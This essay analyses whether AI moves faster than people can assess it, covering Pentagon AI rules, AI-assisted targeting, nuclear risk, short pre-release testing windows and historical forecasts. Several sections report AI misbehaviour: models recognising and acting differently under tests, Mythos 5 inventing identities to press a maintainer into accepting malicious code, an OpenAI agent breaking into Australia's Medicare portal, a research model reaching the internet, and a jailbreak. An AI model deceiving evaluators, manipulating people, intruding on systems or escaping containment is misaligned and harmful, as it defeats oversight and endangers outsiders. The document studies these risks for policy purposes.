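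Other rules have become stricter. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It encourages the use of AI to write software but treats the code as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by people. A human must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. The responsible part of the department must verify that an AI-enabled capability performs well enough, and that the measures against its risks are sufficient, before deploying it.

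The Pentagon still formally requires checks before use, but it needs enough qualified people to carry them out within 30 days. AI can write code much faster than before, but the people who approve safety-critical changes may not read any faster, in which case reviews will either take up more of the schedule or become superficial.

### AI in the war with Iran

AI played a large part in choosing targets in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), US commanders used Anthropic's model Claude, through a system called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace was more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign made 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

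A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single team could hardly have checked them one after another, but 50 teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each. The total therefore does not show how carefully people reviewed the targets. Planners may also have studied many of the sites for years beforehand. Time per target measures only how long people had to decide, and armed forces could in principle have spent years assessing the system that produces the recommendations.

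To find out whether AI caused harm, investigators would need to know how many strikes hit the wrong place or killed civilians unlawfully, how many of those errors began with the AI system, and how many mistakes human analysts would have made with the same information. They cannot learn any of this from the number of targets. Faster targeting could reduce errors if it left analysts more time for difficult cases, or increase them if commanders used all the time saved to strike more targets.

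Kane and Chaudhry warn that when such advice is fluent and gives exact coordinates, it can lead people to trust it too much, a problem psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

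Automation bias has already led to deaths with older military software. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz attributes these losses to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The mistake happened even though the Patriot had been in service for almost twenty years.

Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue to go, and they do not want it to return to its old pace. But they think it has not built up the staff, policies and test facilities needed for the faster pace. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a similar increase in evaluation. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable, controllable AI and repeated the one-month target, but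 assigned no office or money to ensuring that reliability and control. They add that haste can be self-defeating, because troops will avoid a system if they do not know when it fails. The department also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which suggests that orders to move faster do not always work.

### AI and nuclear stability

In nuclear command, a single failure could be catastrophic, and nobody can learn from repeated accidents. Horowitz asks whether AI would make countries more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake or out of fear. He concentrates on *second-strike capability*, a country's ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. His argument has three steps:

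1. A country that is confident it could retaliate does not need to react to a warning at once, since a surprise attack would not disarm it.
2. It therefore gains little from handing decisions to a machine, and would still bear the risk that the machine makes a mistake.
3. A country that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes gains more from speed. It may accept an unreliable system because waiting seems worse.

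On this view, the United States has less reason to take risks with AI in nuclear command than North Korea or perhaps Pakistan. Horowitz thinks the argument could also explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles, such as the Poseidon torpedo, since Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's. He adds that autocratic leaders may also want automation because they do not trust their officers to obey a launch order.

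The argument is plausible, but Horowitz acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle it. The argument also treats a country's confidence as given, although AI might change it. Drones and sensors that can follow mobile missile launchers and submarines could make a secure country feel vulnerable and push it towards the faster, riskier systems it had avoided. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon, because a launcher can move after a sensor finds it and before a missile arrives, and small underwater vehicles have limited power and communicate poorly. He thinks the danger would be greater if all these technologies progressed much faster than experts expect.

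Testing is especially difficult for AI meant to detect a nuclear attack. There are no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers must use simulations. An unusual situation could then produce an unpredictable error. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. A future officer who has come to rely on a better system might not question it.

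AI could also help leaders, who have only a few minutes to respond to a missile launch. If it recognised the launch sooner, they would have more time to look for signs of a false alarm. Horowitz points out that military organisations want their systems to work and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

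He proposes that countries build on these statements with agreements to keep a human in the loop and to share information about accidents involving autonomous systems. But outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a system has, so compliance would be hard to check. Countries that doubt their ability to retaliate, which he considers the most likely to use AI dangerously, would also be the least willing to sign.

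### Useful enough to deploy, but not yet reliable

Horowitz does not think faster progress in AI always increases nuclear risk. If a technology improves slowly, armed forces will probably judge it unready and not deploy it, while one that improves quickly may soon become reliable. He expects the greatest danger when enthusiasm for a system leads armed forces to deploy it while serious safety problems remain. Experts at workshops held for a 2018 RAND study similarly expected the riskiest period to come just after AI makes a new capability possible.

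This is because an AI system causes a disaster only if somebody deploys it and it fails. The table uses invented numbers to show how these two conditions combine.

| Stage of the technology | Chance that it is in use | Chance of a serious failure per year, if in use | Combined chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Useful but unreliable | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Mature | 95% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

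The system in the middle row is four times as reliable as the early one but more than seven times as dangerous overall, because far more people are willing to use it. An armed force could avoid most of this danger by waiting for the mature version, but it would have to do without a useful tool until then.

If the technology passed through the middle stage in half the time, this risk would last half as long, like state risk in the formal models. But the danger also depends on what people believe about the technology. Horowitz describes three periods. Users at first trust a new system too much, then trust it too little after accidents and disappointments, and finally learn from experience what to expect of it. Training and familiarity take time, so better technology may not shorten the first period by much.

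Replacing military AI systems rapidly could prolong the period in which operators don't know when to distrust them. Operators learn this by seeing a system fail, and some of that knowledge is lost if the next model fails in different ways. If an armed force installs a new model every few months, each may be more reliable than the last, but operators may never use one long enough to learn its weaknesses.

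## How much time frontier AI models leave for testing

The Pentagon's difficulty with rapidly changing models starts with its suppliers. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now release a new one every two or three months. Outside testers often get only a week or two with each model before its release, although companies and governments have found some ways to gain time.

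### Days or weeks before release

An AI company tests a new model itself, usually lets a few outside groups test it too, and publishes the findings in a document called a system card. The table shows how long some of those groups had for testing. Most of the figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post that collects statements from system cards and testers' reports. The last figure comes from a 2026 publication by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In the table, AISI stands for the UK government's AI Security Institute.

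| Model | Release | Outside testers | Testing time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Unknown, but recruiting began 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under a week |
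| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not really comparable with the later ones, so they don't show that testing shrank from months to days. The GPT-4 figure counts from when OpenAI began to recruit experts, and the GPT-4o testers worked with versions at several stages of training. METR's testing periods have not become shorter since 2024, but AISI's have, at least for Anthropic's models. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 ten weeks later.

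The post covers only models with a disclosed testing period. Its author had an AI model do the research and checked only some of the entries. Testers of the same model can also get very different amounts of time. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites a Financial Times report that some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week in 2025, whereas METR had about three weeks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for testing most kinds of serious risk. None of the 2025 or 2026 testing periods in the table is that long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that more time would let evaluators design tests for the particular model, repeat them and correct faults in them, so they would miss fewer dangerous abilities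 and raise fewer false alarms. However, company staff would have to supervise the work for longer, and the release might be delayed.

Apollo Research, another outside tester, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Testing of GPT-5.5 found a problem with its safeguards, but time ran out before AISI could properly test the final version of them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix.

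These periods don't include most of the testing, which companies do themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 cites long everyday use by the company's own researchers as its main evidence that the model could not replace them. No outsider could collect this valuable evidence in ten days, but it comes from people whose employer wants to release the model.

New models also arrive fast enough to strain testers. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of 63, 84 and 69 days. Testing each model for 20 working days, or four weeks, would take up between a third and just under half of a team's time. One team could therefore keep up with one such developer comfortably and perhaps two, but not four.

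### Government access before release

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum that the European code recommends.

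Nobody outside the process can say how much of the 30 days the government uses. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Testing by one government may also leave less time for another. In September, AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If two governments test one after the other and the release date does not move, the second has only the time that remains. More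 than days are lost, because AISI had years of experience and its own methods, and might have noticed something the Americans missed.

### Tests that wear out

A test of a dangerous ability is most informative when the model fails it. If a model cannot do a simplified version of a dangerous task, it probably cannot do the real one. Once models pass, testers need a harder test, and until they have one they must rely on judgement.

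Tests now become outdated within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a model must explore to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize results from November in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. He reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

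ARC-AGI-3 measures general reasoning, so a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. But tests for specific dangers have also become less informative. Anthropic used to check whether its models could automate AI research by giving them set tasks. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of these tasks, so the company did not give them to Mythos 5.1. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and its targets were simulated people.

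Anthropic has since built a harder test, CoBench, from problems its own engineers solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at the time and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Few outsiders could build such a test, because it depends on a company's private records.

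The response time therefore includes the time needed to build tests. If a good test takes 12 months to build and models become too capable for it after 8, two teams working in rotation can always have a new one ready. If that happens after 3 months, it takes four teams. Funding more teams can solve this problem, provided they know a year ahead which dangers to test for.

AI companies may not be looking for risks they don't already know about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they would manage catastrophic risks. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies concentrated on a few familiar categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The study scored what companies had written, so some may do more in practice than they promise.

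### Models that recognise a test

Testers also learn less from each test if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of situations of a certain kind, and testers try 300 of them. If it behaves as it would in real use, they have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it recognises 43% of the tests and behaves well in those, only 171 tests are informative and the chance falls to 82%. Getting back to 95% would take about 526 tests, so each hour of testing is only 57% as effective.

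This calculation assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises exactly the tests that tempt it to misbehave, perhaps because the temptation looks contrived, running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the misbehaviour. The testers then need more realistic tests, which take longer to design.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an AI system read transcripts of its behaviour tests alongside signals from inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the system judged that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. But as cheema points out, Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that believes it is in a simulation might take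 risks that it would avoid in real use, and so look more dangerous than it is.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether safety training works. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test run by AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested.

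### Incidents and laws

When testing before release misses a problem, early reports of it can still limit the damage. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that does computer tasks by itself, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

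A frontier model remains its developer's newest for about three months. A government that learns of a fault after that time may be studying a model that people have already stopped using. The delay includes the time OpenAI took to discover the breach, so it does not show how quickly the company reported the breach once it knew.

Disclosure can be much faster. AISI's security team saw data leaving one of its test systems on 28 July, and AISI disclosed the incident a week later, on 4 August. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that investigators reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In one, Mythos 5 invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world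 harm.

AISI was running the test and watching the system, which made prompt disclosure easier. But it had also deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so the test exposed outsiders to the danger it was meant to reveal. More testing of this kind is therefore not automatically safer. An AISI report on the behaviour followed on 23 October, 87 days after the team noticed the problem, so an explanation can come long after even a prompt warning.

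The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

Legislation is slower still, since major laws take years while AI models improve every month. Lawmakers also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for good evidence may leave people unprotected. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the technology keeps changing while governments gather evidence.

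Lawmakers in the European Union and California have dealt with the mismatch partly by relying on the companies' own safety frameworks. A company can revise its framework in weeks, which lets the rules keep up with the models but also lets the company weaken its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that several companies judged their risks relative to their competitors'. If each company accepts slightly more risk than the last one did, standards can fall while every company still complies.

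### Pauses and earlier testing

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company uses its strongest models to search continually for ways out of the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

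The pause shows that a company can stop expensive work at short notice and use the time to build a safeguard. The danger arose during research, before any release. OpenAI had already required an alignment check before internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

But OpenAI paused alone. At one release every ten weeks, eleven days is about a sixth of a cycle, a delay a company may be willing to accept while its rivals keep working. A six-month pause would put it much further behind, and Bengio and colleagues note that firms which delay releases for extra testing risk losing customers to less cautious ones. The proposals to pace the whole industry are meant to remove that disadvantage. A voluntary pause also depends on the company noticing the danger.

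Testing earlier is less disruptive than pausing. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise was not tied to a release, so no launch date limited it. METR (2026) had also recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, 47 days before the model's release. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step beyond its predecessor on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

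The drawback of early testing is that the developer may keep changing the model after the outside testers have finished. METR, for example, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. The case of GPT-5.5's safeguards suggests that early testing needs a shorter check at the end to confirm that its conclusions still hold.

### Restricted release

A company can also release a model to a few users and study it before others get it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a large jump in ability. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, and released a successor to the public nine weeks later. The delay gave the partners time to find and repair weaknesses in their software before many more people had a similar tool.

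Anthropic has since released each model of this class in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Organisations have to apply for access to it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a small group of organisations and then to subscribers, according to *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026). Only trusted users were to get its advanced cybersecurity abilities.

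The general version is only as safe as its safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz writes that this happened after somebody showed the government a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Both models were back on 1 July. The pre-release assessment had not settled whether the safeguards were good enough, but Anthropic could cut off access to the model because it ran on servers the company controlled.

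The reversal would have been impossible if someone had copied the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because no regulator could have recalled the copy. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so anyone who stole them could run the model without the external safeguards. Ord's warning about leaks from Los Alamos applies here, since a restricted release protects the public only as long as the weights stay secure.

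Open-weight models also limit the time gained. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, modify and keep. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. If they catch up in six months, keeping a dangerous ability restricted gives defenders at most six months to prepare, and it helps only if they use the time. Many organisations could realistically patch their software in that time, but hospitals probably could not prepare for a new disease.

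### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies told the US government before the public. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

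In this case, the assessment window opened when the companies found the weaknesses. It closes when someone able and willing to exploit them finds them too. The response has three parts:

1. **Confirming the finding.** Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the United States, had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).
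2. **Designing a replacement.** The US standards agency asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, almost eight years later.
3. **Installing it.** Both companies now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, less than seven months after the announcement. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up theirs.

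If the second step had started in 2026, it would almost certainly have made the margin negative. But cryptographers had already completed it to guard against a different danger, quantum computers. Preparing for one danger can therefore reduce the time needed to respond to another that nobody foresaw.

The margin now depends on how fast each organisation switches and how soon someone else finds the weaknesses. The rediscovery times in the table are invented. Seven months is the companies' target, and three years represents a large organisation with old equipment.

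| Time until someone hostile finds the weaknesses | Margin if the switch takes 7 months | Margin if it takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −1 month | −30 months |
| 12 months | +5 months | −24 months |
| 48 months | +41 months | +12 months |

There is some reason to fear that the first row or two are realistic. Two companies separately found weaknesses at about the same time, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Every other capable laboratory can also learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research.

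Withholding the details also causes problems. A bank that does not know which algorithm is weak cannot decide which systems to replace first. Outside cryptographers cannot check the companies' statement that there is no immediate threat, just as outside physicists could not check the calculation about igniting the atmosphere. In this case, though, a second government has at least looked at it. If the weaknesses affect encryption, new standards will not protect messages that someone has already recorded.

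It is too early to say whether the response will be fast enough. But the case shows that AI can reveal a danger before anyone is known to have exploited it, and that the companies that found it were willing to restrict access to the result.

### AI that speeds up checking

AI can also make some assessments much faster. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks every step. Until recently this took experts years; verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, for example, took 20 person-years.

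In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. The company's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes found and patched bugs first. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

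The two software projects are not directly comparable, because the seL4 team proved that an entire operating-system core meets its specification, while many of the new proofs cover much narrower properties. Still, much of the gain is surely real. Proofs suit AI because nobody has to trust the system that wrote them. A computer checks the steps, and people need to read only the statement being proved.

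Formal verification proves only the properties included in that statement. A proof that a program never misuses memory, for example, does not show that it keeps passwords secret. The problem is harder for AI models, because nobody can yet define "harmless" mathematically. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviour. Formal verification can make the systems around a model safer, such as the software meant to contain it, but it cannot replace tests of the model.

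### What automated research would and would not speed up

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if AI systems take over much of AI research. Many copies of an automated researcher could run at once, day and night, given enough computing power. They could test ideas for safeguards as well as for stronger models. AI agents also leave logs of everything they do, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and AI tools could do some of the auditing.

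Automated researchers would also produce far more code, experiments and decisions each week than people do, so there would be more work to check. If companies then employ fewer researchers, fewer people will understand the work well enough to notice a mistake. Companies could use the time that automation saves for supervision, but Chan and colleagues note that a company might instead use it to make models more capable.

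Some steps would take about as long as before. People would still have to read and understand results before they could take responsibility for them. Displaced workers would still need time to retrain, and governments would need time to agree on rules. Suppose a safety project takes ten weeks, including four for human review and decisions, and a capability project also takes ten weeks but includes only one for review and decisions. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the safety project takes 4.6 weeks and the capability project 1.9. Safety work is then about twice as fast as before, and capability work about five times as fast.

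Nobody has measured these shares, and Chan and colleagues say there is little data on whether AI helps safety teams more or less than others. But evidence from Anthropic fits the general picture. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, its technical staff reported being about four times as productive as without AI, while the company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR suspects that the staff's figure was too high, but part of the difference may come from steps that AI did not speed up.

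METR also found that Mythos 5.1 was strongest at tasks with a clear score and plenty of feedback, and below expert level at those needing open-ended judgement. Making a model faster or better at a benchmark is often the first kind of task, as is proving a theorem about software, but deciding which unknown danger to look for takes open-ended judgement. If this pattern lasts, AI will shorten the well-defined parts of an assessment, and people will still have to do the rest.

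### Does slow adoption leave more time?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, people have longer to respond than the pace of new models suggests. But AI has gained users very quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. More than half the population used it in some countries, though the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

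The spread of AI agents is a better measure of how much people rely on AI than general use is, because users let agents act on their behalf. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's agent within a month and a half. However, people can open an account without letting the agent handle their finances.

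Software development, which has adopted AI faster than almost any other field, gives Narayanan and Kapoor better support. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Some step between writing code and releasing a product, perhaps review, testing or deciding what to build, did not speed up nearly as much.

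Slow adoption therefore gives time to deal with harms that come from relying on AI, but AI can also harm people who never adopted it. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and could have done so whether or not Medicare used such agents itself. A bank that uses no AI still depends on the cryptography in which AI has found weaknesses. Being slow to change protects the bank from faulty new tools, but it also delays replacing that cryptography.

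## Forecasts and how much warning they gave

People can prepare for a technology before it exists, but they usually rely on a forecast to decide when to start. Suppose a safeguard takes six years to prepare and forecasters expect the technology in 2032. A government that wants to finish just in time starts work in 2026. If the technology arrives in 2028, the government has had only two years to prepare, and the public must wait another four for the safeguard.

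More generally, let F be the expected year of arrival, A the actual year, and b how many years early a planner aims to finish. The planner finishes the safeguard in year F − b, which is A − F + b years before the technology arrives. This margin doesn't depend on how long the work takes, as long as there is still time to start on schedule. Without a buffer, if the technology arrives four years early, the safeguard will be four years late, whether the work takes six years or twenty.

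The assessment window may have opened long before 2026, and the forecast only affects how much of that time people use. If the technology arrives in 2040, the safeguard goes unused for eight years and may not suit the version that appears. Expecting a technology too soon can also shorten the window, if a country rushes to build it because it thinks a rival is close.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

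In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the lecture in a newspaper. By his own account, it irritated him, and he thought of the chain reaction while crossing a London street that day. Ord notes some doubt about whether it happened the same day and whether Szilard already had an exponential reaction in mind. Rutherford repeated his view until he died in 1937, five years before the first reactor worked.

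Rutherford was right about the method his colleagues used, which was to split atoms by firing protons at them from an accelerator. It used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to rule out methods that nobody had yet thought of. He may have been less certain in private, since Ord cites evidence that Rutherford warned a government minister that nuclear energy might one day decide wars.

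After Rutherford's colleagues split the atom in 1932, a newspaper overestimated what would follow. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes its report that "limitless energy" might transform civilisation and multiply the available electrical power 160 times.

Forecasts remained poor even after the discovery of fission. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, which made a bomb look impractical. Nine months later Frisch and Peierls estimated that a pound or two would be enough, which was far too low but helped persuade Britain to start work. In 1941 a British committee put the cost of a plant to make the uranium at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

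Ord concludes that a dismissal by prominent experts is much weaker evidence against a technology than people tend to think. That seems right, but people remember mistaken dismissals more readily than the many correct ones. Rutherford's remark probably delayed preparations very little. Until fission was discovered in 1938, nobody knew which element would work, so a more hopeful forecast would have given governments little to prepare for.

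### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that it was mass-producing them. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the US intelligence agencies' projections of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

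| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' projection | Air Force's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

In a *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960, the agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the planned rate of production and could not positively identify a single operational launch site. They relied instead on assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted, and different agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. Even the lowest estimate was more than twice the actual number.

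The analysts had judged the missile fairly well, including its weight and the size of its warhead. But they greatly overestimated how many would be deployed, because they did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles while engineers developed a better one. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, also blame Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev's boasts and biased analysis.

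According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Part of this was a response to real Soviet tests rather than to the faulty projections, but the fear of falling behind clearly added to the pressure for speed. Even after learning that it was ahead, the United States deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

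Better observation made the forecasts more accurate. In September 1961, with new evidence on the launch sites, the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) projected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual figure was 91. The Air Force dissented again and expected about 250.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

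Driverless cars arrived much later than their developers predicted. In September 2012, when California passed a law on testing them, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million driverless Tesla taxis by the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

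The delay gave regulators more time. California's law gave the state's motor vehicle agency until January 2015 to write rules for public use. The agency finished in 2018, more than three years late, but before any company offered driverless rides to the public there. If Brin had been right, the rules would have come after the technology arrived.

Acting on a premature forecast can also do harm. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has since admitted his predictions about jobs were wrong. Training a radiologist takes about a decade, so a country that had followed his advice would now be heading for a shortage it could not quickly fix.

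### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI experts, company leaders, the general public, himself and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The table gives his main examples. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

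| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
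| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

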